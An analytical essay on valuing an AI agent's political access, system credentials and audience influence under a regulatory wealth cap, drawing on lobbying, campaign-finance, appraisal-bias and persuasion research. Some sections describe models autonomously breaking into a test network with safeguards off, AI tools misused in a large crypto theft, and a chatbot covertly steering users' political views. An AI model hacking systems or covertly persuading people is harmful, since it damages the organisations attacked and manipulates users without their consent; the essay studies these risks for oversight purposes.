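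In *The Power of K Street*, the same researchers summarise an earlier version of the work, which put the loss at just over 20%, or $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, for at least three years. An appraiser could apply the income method to this figure. At a discount rate of 15%, three yearly payments of $177,000 are worth about $404,000 today.

The fees clients paid for the use of a lobbyist's connection are better evidence than most valuations of access, because they are actual payments. But they are closer to a rent than a sale price, since the lobbyist could not have sold the connection itself. They are also the lobbyist's revenue, not profit. The clients presumably expected to gain more than they paid, but the fees don't show how much more.

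Later research mostly agrees that connections matter. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* cites Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), who argue that connections add more to a lobbyist's revenue than expertise in an issue does, and McCrain (2018), who finds that ties between former and current congressional staff are highly valuable. Public records miss some lobbying, and d’Este and coauthors estimate that the work of unregistered lobbyists is worth $149 million in revenue, mostly at the largest and most active firms.

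An AI agent would leave similar evidence in its invoices if it sold introductions, but not if it kept a connection for its own use.

### Ties to Suharto

Share prices can reflect the value of connections that a company uses but doesn't sell. In a 2001 study, the economist Raymond Fisman looked at Indonesian companies with ties to President Suharto. Rumours about Suharto's health spread repeatedly in his last years in power, and each one made it seem more likely that the companies would lose their patron. Fisman compared how far share prices fell at closely connected companies and at less connected ones.

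Fisman had to scale up the falls that followed rumours of Suharto's illness to estimate the effect of his death. Investment bankers in Jakarta had estimated that the whole market would drop 20% if he died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market falls 2% on a rumour, a tenth of the full drop, and that the most connected companies fall by 2.3 percentage points more than unconnected ones. Suharto's death would then cost the most connected companies ten times as much, or 23% of their value. Fisman's actual estimate for these companies was also about 23%, according to a *survey paper on corruption* (2012).

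The result is only as reliable as the bankers' guess. If they had said 10% instead of 20%, the same share prices would have implied that the ties were worth half as much.

Fisman measured how much investors thought Suharto's favour was worth to the companies that had it, not what those companies had paid for it. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank working paper, comes closer to measuring the loss to others. It reports that connected firms lost substantial market share after Suharto resigned, so rivals had probably been losing business to them, but the overall effect on competition was modest.

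Fisman and colleagues later applied the method to companies with ties to Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, and found that the ties were worth roughly nothing. The value of a tie depends on how much the official can and will do for a friend, so an appraiser can't apply a percentage from one country to another. The method also requires listed shares and public news about a single connection, and the operator of an AI agent may have neither.

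### Why there is so little money in politics

In the early 1970s, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why campaign contributions were so small compared with the value of the policies at stake. If contributions bought policy, the price should rise until it approached what the policy was worth. For example, if a firm could secure a $10 million tax break by giving $100,000, its rivals should be willing to give far more to get the break for themselves or to stop it.

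The answer matters for a cap, because it determines whether the cost of political access is a fair guide to its value.

One answer is that contributions buy very little. In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed earlier studies and found that only one in four supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Their own analysis controlled for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituents, and found little relationship between money and votes. This raises the question of why organised interests give at all. In a 2002 draft, they argue that people give largely to take part in politics, much as they might support a football club, rather than to buy policy. If this is right, a contribution is cheap because it buys little, and an appraiser who uses its cost to value the influence it buys will not be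 far wrong.

Others think money buys access to lawmakers rather than their votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with a political organisation that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members in their districts. All the members were campaign donors, but only a randomly chosen group of offices learned this before replying. The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available 12.5% of the time when the office knew it was dealing with donors, compared with 2.4% when it thought they were ordinary constituents.

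With so few offices, those percentages represent only a small number of meetings. But the random draw makes it hard to argue that donors got more meetings because they were better informed or more persistent. The experiment doesn't show what the meetings achieved. It also doesn't give a price per meeting, because the offices learned that the visitors were donors but not how much they had given.

*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that access has little value in itself but can lead to influence over more important decisions, starting with the drafting of a bill. If so, researchers who look only at final votes could miss much of what the money bought.

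Access may also depend on the type of official and the type of request. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors got better access. But officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, so they had less room for favouritism than a politician deciding whether to accept a meeting.

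A third answer is that most of the money goes to lobbying instead. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues report in *The Power of K Street* that spending on federal lobbying roughly doubled between 1998 and 2009, to about $4 billion a year. That makes the puzzle smaller but doesn't remove it, because the federal budget is trillions of dollars. The lack of enforceable contracts may explain part of the remaining gap. If a politician can't be held to delivering a policy, a sensible buyer would pay much less than the policy is worth, even if money often secured it.

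The evidence that contributions buy meetings is stronger than the evidence that they buy votes, and it suggests that a meeting's cost is a poor guide to its value. If a $2,000 contribution gets an agent's operator a meeting that changes one clause of a bill, that clause could be worth millions to the operator. The same contribution could also lead only to a polite conversation, and an appraiser can't tell from the amount paid which of these happened.

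### Breaking into a network for $168

The cost of access to a computer system is easier to measure, at least in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company. The network followed many standard security practices, and the institute left no deliberate way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

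The newer model was also much cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures for a typical success:

| Model | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 15.4 hours |

These prices come from a test network, so they don't show what it would cost to break into a real company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and responding, the network had no cloud systems or real users, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. The prices also cover only the use of the model, and a criminal would have to consider the risk of prison as well.

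Still, a large error in the figure would not change the conclusion for a cap. If a regulator valued access to a network at $168, the example agent could hold access to nearly 24,000 networks within the $4 million left under the cap after its cash. If the true cost were a hundred times higher, it could still hold access to 238 networks.

A cap based on replacement cost would also lower the counted value of a password when its network becomes cheaper to break into, even though the password can do just as much damage as before. The cost fell by 61% from one model to the next, so the cap would have cut the counted value of every comparable password by the same percentage.

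A regulator could reasonably refuse to count a break-in as a way to replace access, since it would be odd to value a password at the cost of stealing one. The replacement-cost method would then give no figure, as with other holdings that nobody can rebuild.

### A tool in a $6.3 billion theft

Losses can differ greatly in size from costs. On 29 October 2026, thieves moved about $6.34 billion in digital assets out of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed North Korea (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

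According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers spent months preparing. They gained control of an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process, then used it and Binance's internal AI tools to reach two engineers' devices. On one device, they found a credential with wider permissions.

Nobody would have valued the access those tools provided at billions of dollars beforehand. That access presumably had no sale price, and Binance had installed the tools to help its own staff. Outsiders misused them, so the danger didn't depend on the tools having harmful aims. A measure of value to the holder would therefore have missed the danger even if an appraiser had understood the tools' purpose perfectly.

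Valuing access through the tools at the full $6.34 billion would be just as wrong, because the theft also depended on the other steps. Suppose the fake recruitment, the AI tools and the credential were each essential, and nothing else was. A with-and-without comparison would then assign the whole $6.34 billion to each, or about $19 billion in all, while the Shapley value would assign each $2.11 billion. But an appraiser can make that calculation only after investigators have worked out which steps were essential.

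Even the size of the loss is uncertain. Binance said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or blocked, subject to verification. If it recovered all of that, the loss would be closer to $3.5 billion. Both figures change with cryptocurrency prices.

### Three zeros for one password

In the example, the agent holds an administrator credential for a client's servers, and the client pays it nothing extra for doing so.

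| Method | Reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange value | The agent can't transfer it, so nobody can lawfully buy it | $0 |
| Historical cost | The client charged nothing for it | $0 |
| Income | It brings in no income of its own | $0 |

An appraiser could follow each of the three methods honestly and still value the credential at zero. All three give zero because no money has changed hands, so their agreement is not independent evidence of what the credential is worth.

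A figure based on possible loss would start from the client instead of the agent. It would measure how much worse off the client and its customers could be if someone misused the credential, whether that was the agent or an intruder who had taken control of it. Suppose the worst plausible misuse would cost them $20 million. A regulator could use that sum or multiply it by the probability of misuse:

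expected loss = probability of misuse × loss if it happens

| Basis | Value of the credential | Total with the agent's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with a 0.1% chance of misuse | $20,000 | $1.02 million |
| Expected loss, with a 5% chance of misuse | $1 million | $2 million |
| Worst case | $20 million | $21 million |

The expected loss makes sense if the regulator wants to let trustworthy agents hold more than careless ones. But there is little evidence for estimating the probability of misuse, and raising the estimate from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the value by 50. An insurance premium might help, because an insurer that sets the probability too low loses money when it pays out. But insurers would need far more experience of agents misusing credentials before their premiums gave a reliable estimate, and a premium would also include the insurer's costs and profit.

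Using the worst case avoids having to estimate a probability, but it would prevent the agent from holding almost any administrator credential at a large company, since one outage there could cost more than $5 million. Someone must also decide which disasters are plausible. Before October, many people would probably have called a $6 billion theft through a chain of ordinary staff devices far-fetched.

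The client can estimate the damage better than the agent can, since it knows what its servers do and would suffer much of the damage itself. But it might leave out its customers' losses, especially if it wants the agent to keep working.

One advantage of valuing access by possible loss is that people can lower the value by making the system safer. If good backups reduce the client's worst case to $3 million, the credential's value falls to $3 million, and the danger falls with it. The drawback is that the value can also rise without the agent doing anything, for example when the client moves its payroll onto the same servers.

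Possible loss should not be added to cash, though, unless the system controls money. The Binance thieves took roughly what the exchange lost, so a credential for a payment system can be illegally turned into wealth close to the amount at risk. Wrecking the example client's servers would cost the client up to $20 million but bring the agent nothing, so counting that loss as wealth would make the agent give up useful holdings for no good reason. Adding up possible losses would also count the same danger twice if the agent had two passwords for the same servers.

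A separate limit on possible loss avoids most of these problems. A regulator could set it at, say, $1 million for each system, however many passwords the agent has for it. For the agent to keep the credential, the client would have to narrow the credential's permissions or improve its own backups until the worst possible loss fell below that amount. The credential would not count toward the agent's $5 million cap.

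## Whether social influence can be priced

Nobody can lawfully buy the example agent's administrator credential, but many people would pay to reach its newsletter's 400,000 subscribers. Advertisers, campaigns and publishers buy influence every day, but they don't all buy the same thing. The price of an audience may also be a poor measure of what its owner can get people to do.

### An audience, a reputation and a change of mind

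An audience is a set of people the holder can reach. Companies pay for temporary access to one through sponsored posts, advertisements and rented mailing lists, and sometimes they buy a subscriber list outright. They usually pay per thousand names or views. This price covers delivery of a message, so the buyer pays the same whether or not anyone believes it.

A good reputation makes people more willing to believe its owner or buy from them. Firms pay for celebrity endorsements and for licences to use brand names, and valuers estimate what whole brands are worth. These fees don't reflect the value of a reputation when its owner uses it without charge, such as to back a friend's candidacy.

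Most buyers ultimately want a change in opinion or behaviour. Some pay for it directly, as when a shop pays a blogger a commission on each sale made through the blogger's link. This works only if someone can trace the result to the message, and a secret ballot prevents this for votes.

Public-relations firms long blurred these distinctions with advertising value equivalency, which prices press coverage at the cost of the same space as advertising. If a half-page advertisement costs $20,000, a half-page article is valued at $20,000. Some firms then multiplied the figure, on the theory that readers trust articles more than advertisements. In 2010, measurement specialists meeting in Barcelona rejected the practice in guidelines called the Barcelona Principles. They objected that an advertising rate is the cost of space and does not show whether anyone read the article, believed it or acted on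 it. A hostile article can score as highly as a flattering one. An appraiser could still use advertising rates to estimate what the agent would earn by selling space in its newsletter, but not to estimate its influence on readers.

Brand valuers try to measure the effect of a reputation, but their estimates differ widely. In 2025, Interbrand valued Apple's brand at about $471 billion, Brand Finance at about $575 billion and Kantar at about $1.3 trillion. Interbrand estimates how much of the company's profit the brand accounts for, Brand Finance uses the relief-from-royalty method, and Kantar relies heavily on consumer surveys. The highest figure is 2.8 times the lowest, even though Apple publishes audited accounts and its shares are publicly traded. An appraiser valuing a newsletter's reputation would usually have neither audited accounts nor a share price to work from.

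### A cap on gifts to politicians

US campaign-finance law already applies a dollar limit to influence by capping what a donor may give a federal candidate. Gifts in kind count at the "usual and normal charge", meaning their price in the market where people would ordinarily buy them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes mailing lists among its examples of such gifts. Maryland has a similar rule for its own elections. Maryland Regulations' *Mailing List* (2019) values a donated email list by industry practice at the time the committee receives it.

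The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the federal contribution limits, has to judge a gift by its substance, whatever its form. A group called Ready for Ron wanted to give Ron DeSantis, then a possible presidential candidate, a petition with each signer's email address or phone number. According to *RFR v. FEC* (2023), the FEC decided that the petition was really a contact list and that its market value exceeded the limit.

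Email lists have market prices, because organisations rent them to one another. In 2019, Kris Kobach's Senate campaign rented the email addresses of 295,000 donors to We Build the Wall, a non-profit he served as general counsel, for $2,000. The campaign defended the price by arguing that the list was non-political and that no campaign had tested it. The FEC (2022) replied that these people had given $25 million towards a border wall. One of the cheapest comparable lists it could find cost $35 per thousand addresses. At that rate, a single use of the We Build the Wall list would have cost about $10,300, and the agreement allowed at least six uses. Kobach had also drafted the agreement and given an opinion on the price. The campaign and the organisation settled for a $30,000 penalty, according to The Lawrence Times' *Kobach’s U.S. Senate campaign, We Build the Wall hit by $30,000 fine*.

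This case was fairly easy because the price was too low by any available comparison. The FEC found it much harder to value a list that a political committee had built for Senator John Ashcroft.

### Five values for Ashcroft's list

Ashcroft had founded the committee, Spirit of America, which spent $1.7 million building a list of about 80,000 names. In 1998, it gave him ownership of the list in return for the use of his name and signature in its fundraising letters. He then licensed the list to his own Senate campaign, to which the committee could legally give only $5,000 per election.

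The commissioners disagreed about how much the campaign had received. Mason and Toner, two of the six commissioners, set out the votes and their own view in *Statement of Reasons*. The table also includes the staff's reasoning for their proposal, from the FEC's *General Counsel's Report #4*.

| Basis | Size of the gift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building the list | $1.7 million | Failed, 1–5 |
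| Income from renting out the list, plus the campaign's own use at $110 per thousand names | $254,917 | Failed, 3–3 |
| Only the rental income that the committee had earned and passed to the campaign | $112,962 | Carried, 5–1 |
| Sale price of a similar list, at about 50 cents a name | $40,000 | Mason and Toner's fallback |
| A fair swap of the list for Ashcroft's signature | $0 | Mason and Toner's view |

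The $112,962 was a compromise that avoided valuing the list by counting only money already paid. The penalty was $37,000, according to the FEC's *MUR #5181*.

Mason and Toner made a strong argument against valuing donor lists by their cost. Letters sent to find new donors also bring in donations, which an appraiser should deduct from the cost of sending them. A very successful mailing can pay for itself, so this method would value the best lists at zero and the worst failures most highly. Replacement cost could therefore rank audiences in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem than untidy invoices.

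Comparable sales also had problems. The commission had recently accepted a sale of one political list at about 50 cents a name and rejected $2.75 a name for another as too high. The staff's figure of $254,917 also left out what they called a significant and unique value to Ashcroft's campaign, since everyone on the list had already responded to a letter with his signature. The staff had looked for an independent expert on political mailing lists but found none without ties to a major party.

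In *Statement of Reasons*, the commission's chair, Weintraub, disputed that the swap was fair. Ashcroft could hire and fire the executive director who signed the agreement for the committee, and the committee had already used Ashcroft's signature free for about seven months. Weintraub added that if a politician's signature has a dollar value, every politician who lends one to a committee is making a contribution. Yet the FEC's staff knew of no committee that had ever reported such a contribution.

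That argument is persuasive against the swap, but it also shows a large gap in the cap, which counts the list but not the reputation that made people answer the letters. The rules also exempt volunteers' unpaid work, news commentary and most unpaid activity by individuals on the internet, so a celebrity can recommend a candidate to ten million followers without using any of the contribution limit. By contrast, the exemption for an individual's travel costs on behalf of a candidate stops at $1,000 per election, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

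Lawmakers have good reason to exempt endorsements, because counting them would restrict political speech. A cap on an AI agent's holdings has a different purpose. If the cap copied the exemption, a mailing list the agent bought would count toward the limit, but the trust the agent gained from millions of people would not.

### Measuring the effect instead

A regulator could try to avoid market prices by measuring how far an agent can change people's minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. They count two steps, since people have to receive a message and then accept it:

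people moved = people reached × share of them who change their minds

Experiments have now measured the second factor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

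The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Letting the debaters study and practise against the AI didn't close the gap.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Before that, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Limiting how much an agent may write to each person might therefore reduce its influence in a way that limiting its wealth would not.

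The fourth experiment measured the effect in money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. This is about as close as anyone has come to a cash value for a persuasive conversation, but it can't be scaled up safely, because nobody could give more than £1 and the money was a bonus from the study.

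The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, the researchers could not detect an effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is more attention than an agent can count on from strangers.

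### Eight weeks against one conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

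The researchers estimated how many people would have changed their vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point figure ranges from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero. But a more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small effect.

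The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. This limited reach explains only part of the gap. People with more opportunities to hear the argument were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention persuades much less than a full discussion.

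The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Given how quickly the effects in the British experiments faded, the 21 points might have shrunk a good deal by the following month. The covert chatbot was also deliberately restrained, and a less cautious company could push harder. But that would risk losing users, because even the restrained chatbot made people less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

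The same model can have almost no influence or a great deal, depending on whether people agree to talk with it. Influence also depends on which model is used. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. An operator could increase an agent's influence by switching models, without gaining any subscribers.

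### What 20,000 readers can do

Suppose, as before, that 5% of the example newsletter's subscribers, or 20,000 people, read each issue. The next table uses the two American results, although newsletter readers may respond quite differently from chatbot users.

| What the agent does | People reached | Share who change their minds | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions its view in passing | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
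| Invites readers to a conversation, and 2% accept | 400 | 21% | 84 |
| Invites readers to a conversation, and 10% accept | 2,000 | 21% | 420 |

The more persuasive method persuades more people overall only if at least about 5% of readers accept the invitation. Nobody can look up that percentage, and it would probably differ between a gardening newsletter and a tax newsletter.

The importance of persuading 200 people depends on how they vote, how close the election is and when they are persuaded. If they switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 400 votes, which could decide a close local election but would not change the result of one with a margin of 10,000. If the effect faded as it did in the British experiments, only about 30 of the 200 would still hold their new view after ten months. An article published the day after the election would change no votes.

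The agent could also make money from its readers by promoting an asset it holds, as Terminal of Truths did with its token. The same readers would be worth much less to an agent with nothing to promote.

A regulator can't use a measured effect in place of a price unless it also specifies the issue, the audience and the date. Experiments are more useful for deciding which uses of an audience need limits than for estimating the audience's dollar value.

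### A price for the newsletter

Suppose the agent could attract subscribers through advertising at $2 each, and a similar newsletter recently sold for $5 a subscriber. The table also uses the 50 cents a name that the FEC accepted for a political mailing list. The totals include the agent's $1.0 million of cash and the $3.5 million saving on its compute, but not its dataset.

| Basis | Price per subscriber | Newsletter | Total |
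|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a political mailing list | $0.50 | $0.2 million | $4.7 million |
| Cost of rebuilding | $2 | $0.8 million | $5.3 million |
| Comparable newsletter sale | $5 | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |

The agent stays within its $5 million cap at the lowest price and exceeds it at the other two. The lowest price, that of a mailing list, is the easiest to reject because the buyer of a list gets names and addresses, while the owner of a newsletter has people who expect to hear from it.

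The choice between $2 and $5 is less clear-cut. The $2 covers persuading someone to sign up, but not getting them to read. If only 5% of new subscribers read each issue, the agent would pay $40 per reader. Buyers who pay $5 are probably paying for loyalty that takes years to build, or for the income an existing list could earn while a new one was still growing.

$2.0 million is therefore the better figure for a value-denominated cap, provided the comparable newsletter has similar readers. It still reflects what a typical owner could earn, mostly from advertising and subscriptions. It leaves out the agent's own persuasive skill, which the buyer wouldn't get, and it doesn't rise in the week before an election.

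A regulator could count the $2.0 million and separately restrict the uses that the price doesn't reflect, for example by forbidding the agent to recommend candidates or promote assets it holds. Any subscriber could check the published issues for violations. Private replies to readers would be much harder to check, and an agent could use them to hold the long conversations that moved opinion most.

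## How far valuations lean towards the party being valued

An operator near its cap would rather value the example newsletter at $0.8 million than at $2.0 million, and the dataset at $0.2 million than at $6.0 million. Each low figure has some argument behind it, so a regulator can't tell from one valuation whether the appraiser was biased. Researchers can tell from many:

reported value = true value + lean + honest error

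The lean is the average amount by which valuations favour the party being valued. Honest errors fall on both sides of the true value and tend to cancel out, but a lean doesn't.

Independent errors partly cancel within an agent's total, but errors in the same direction add up. Suppose an agent has three holdings that are hard to price, with a typical honest error of $0.5 million on each. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is √3 × $0.5 million, or about $0.87 million, in either direction. If the operator instead understates every value by $0.5 million, the total is $1.5 million too low.

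### Homes with two appraisals

American housing offers the cleanest comparison. A mortgage lender orders an appraisal after the buyer and seller have agreed a price, and the appraiser normally knows that price. An appraisal below it can delay or prevent the sale, so everyone who profits from the sale hopes the appraisal will at least match the price.

In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) studied 8,533 foreclosed homes that were appraised twice within six months, between 2012 and 2015. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders and employed three of the four researchers, ordered the first appraisal before it put the home up for sale. The second appraiser worked for the buyer's lender and knew the contract price. Nobody altered the homes between the two appraisals.

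The second appraisal was 5.7% higher on average, or 4.2% higher after adjustment for changes in local prices. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues put the difference at 4.2% to 8.3%.

Some of that difference could be legitimate, since an agreed price is good evidence of what a home is worth. But if appraisers were only giving that evidence proper weight, the second appraisals would be closer to the contract price than the first. Instead, the first appraisals averaged 1.0% below the eventual contract price, and the second averaged 4.0% above it. About 93% of the second appraisals were at or above the contract price, and 19.2% matched it to the dollar, compared with 3.0% of the first.

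Appraisers who knew the price chose more expensive comparable homes, adjusted their prices further upwards and weighted them differently. If a plain average of the adjusted prices already reached the contract price, they usually left it alone. If it fell short, they nearly always gave the more expensive homes more weight. The first appraisers' weighting did not change in this way at the contract price. In a second paper, *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (2019), the same team identified these weights as the main source of bias and found more bias when appraisers valued homes for loan officers and brokers they worked with often.

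An appraiser could also use weights to lower a valuation under a cap. The three licences for data like the example agent's cost $1.0 million, $2.4 million and $6.0 million, an average of $3.13 million. The appraiser could weight them 80%, 15% and 5% and still truthfully say that all three deals had counted. The result would be $1.46 million, which fits if the agent has $1.5 million left under the cap.

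The homes also show how much appraisers honestly disagree. The two appraisers reported different numbers of bedrooms in 8.7% of cases and agreed on a home's condition only 55.9% of the time. The second appraiser gave slightly better ratings on average, but the disagreements mostly went both ways and look like carelessness or vague definitions.

*Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examined comparable homes that the same appraiser had described more than once. Some appraisers seemed to play down a comparable home's features when the contract price of the home they were valuing was higher than a computer model's estimate, which made the home they were valuing look better by comparison. Because the same person gave both descriptions of the house, this isn't an honest difference of opinion.

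### One start-up, two values

House sellers want high appraisals, whereas a cap rewards low ones. Start-ups want both, depending on who is asking.

When a start-up sells new shares to investors, the press usually values the whole company by multiplying the price of a new share by the total number of shares of all classes. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, tested this on 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported values above $1 billion. They used the companies' legal filings to value each class of shares separately. The reported values averaged 48% above their estimates, and 14 were more than double the estimate.

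The payments company Square shows how the gap arises. In 2014, it sold shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares and options gave a headline value of $6 billion. But Square had also promised the new investors at least $18.56 a share if it went public, ahead of all other shareholders. In a 2017 draft, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the company was worth $2.2 billion at the time of the sale. Square went public in 2015 at $9 a share.

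A company's valuation can be too high because the price investors actually paid for protected shares is applied to shares without the same protection. This error doesn't necessarily mean that the appraiser favours the company. An appraiser who uses the price of a one-year licence to value data that an agent owns outright makes the reverse mistake and gets a figure that is too low. Gornall and Strebulaev also accept that a company may grant investors generous terms because money is hard to raise, not to inflate its headline value.

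The tax valuations are closer to the situation under a cap. Start-ups value their ordinary shares for tax when they grant stock options to staff, and a low value reduces the tax. Gornall and Strebulaev say that these valuations commonly use assumptions that lower the result. They cite figures from eShares, a valuation firm, in which the headline price is 186% above the tax value for a typical company at its third major funding round. In their own model, the headline price typically overstates the value by 37%. A headline price of $10 would therefore correspond to a tax value of about $3.50 and a modelled value of about $7.30. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of companies, but a tax value about half the modelled one is a much larger gap than the 4.2% for homes, and it favours the company paying for the valuation.

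### Bonds and private funds

Different mutual funds often hold the same corporate bond, and each must price it at the end of the month. Their prices differ because many bonds trade rarely. Cici, Gibson and Merrick, in *Missing the Marks?*, examined American funds from 1995 to 2006 and found that prices differed more for bonds with low credit ratings, long terms or small issues, which are usually the hardest to sell.

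Most of the disagreement between funds over a bond's price could be honest. In 2002, a public system called TRACE began publishing the prices of bond trades. *Market transparency and the marking precision of bond mutual fund managers* (Cici, Gündüz and colleagues, 2014) measured the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of funds' prices for the same bond. For large bonds with good credit ratings, this gap shrank by 20% to 83% after publication began. Some managers had evidently disagreed because they lacked information. Other changes may have helped narrow the gap, but the researchers found a similar effect when they compared bonds that joined the system at different times.

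The earlier study also found a pattern that missing information doesn't explain. Funds tended to price bonds higher after doing worse than their benchmark, and lower after doing better. This makes their returns look steadier and the funds look less risky. The pattern was strongest in funds that didn't explicitly explain how they priced bonds and that held the bonds with the most uncertain values. For a cap, these managers' willingness to price low when it suited them matters more than the average direction of their errors.

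The evidence from private equity is less settled. Private equity funds buy whole companies or large stakes in them, and their managers report values to investors for years before selling. Managers have most to gain from high values when they are raising money for their next fund. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019), in *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, found that some managers with poor results inflated their reported returns while fundraising. Those managers were less likely to raise another fund, so investors may have noticed the inflation.

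*Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study that found no inflated values for individual deals. Returns peaked around fundraising because good early investments had already risen, while weak later ones had yet to fall. Managers had also rushed to spend their remaining money before asking for more. A fund's total can look inflated even when each valuation was fair at the time. A regulator who sees an agent's counted total dip just before a review should therefore consider ordinary explanations too.

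The most relevant result for a cap is Brown and colleagues' finding that the best-performing funds appeared to understate their values. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, managers who are doing well have reason to be conservative because investors punish aggressive valuations.

### Art for heirs and art for museums

Under American tax law, a low valuation reduces the tax on a painting left to heirs or given to a relative, while a high valuation increases the owner's income tax deduction for a painting given to a museum. If appraisers were merely unsure what art is worth, they would err in the same way in both cases.

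The IRS has had an Art Advisory Panel since 1968. Its members are dealers, curators and scholars, who serve unpaid and review appraisals from tax returns under audit. According to the IRS, the members don't know who the taxpayer is or whether the value is for a charitable deduction or for estate and gift tax. They therefore can't bring in more tax by lowering values for deductions and raising them for estates and gifts.

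The table uses the IRS's *Annual Summary Report for 2004* and *Annual Summary Report for 2008*, and the Federal Register's *Art Advisory Panel-Notice of Availability of Report of 2014 Closed Meetings* (2015). The changes in total value include the items whose values the panel accepted.

| Year | Estates and gifts: raised / lowered | Change in total value | Charity: raised / lowered | Change in total value |
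|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 322 / 99 | +21% | 0 / 69 | −57% |
| 2008 | 456 / 59 | +35% | 10 / 22 | +0.2% |
| 2014 | 107 / 82 | +23% | Not stated, 6 items in all | −55% |

The counts and totals are better evidence than the percentages the press usually reports. For example, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Panel Says Donors Exaggerate Value of Artwork* reported a 75% cut in 2000 for charity items and a 47% rise for estates and gifts. But those figures cover only the overvalued charity items and the undervalued estate and gift items. Suppose every appraiser is honest, but half of their figures are 20% too high and half are 20% too low. The panel would cut the high ones by 17% and raise the low ones by 25%. A report giving only the cuts for charity and the rises for estates would seem to show widespread cheating.

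In 2004, the panel raised more than three estate and gift values for each one it lowered, and it raised no charity values. Honest error alone doesn't produce that pattern. The charity evidence is thin, though, because the 184 charity items in 2004 came from only seven cases, so one or two donors' appraisers could account for most of the cuts. In 2008, the panel raised ten charity values and lowered 22, and the increases added up to slightly more than the cuts.

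Estate and gift valuations lean low in all three years, though the pattern is weaker for gifts in 2014. That year, the panel added $47.5 million to the 49 gift values it raised and took only $14.4 million off the 51 it lowered. The undervaluations were therefore much larger, although the counts alone might suggest honest disagreement.

Part of this lean may come from how the IRS selects returns for audit. It has good reason to choose returns where estates look undervalued or donations look overvalued. Even if all appraisals were honest, that choice would fill the sample with errors in the taxpayers' favour. Auditors had less influence over which items the panel saw, because under the rules in 2004 and 2008, works worth $20,000 or more from any return under audit went to the panel. The panel's figures are therefore good evidence about audited taxpayers but weaker evidence about everyone else.

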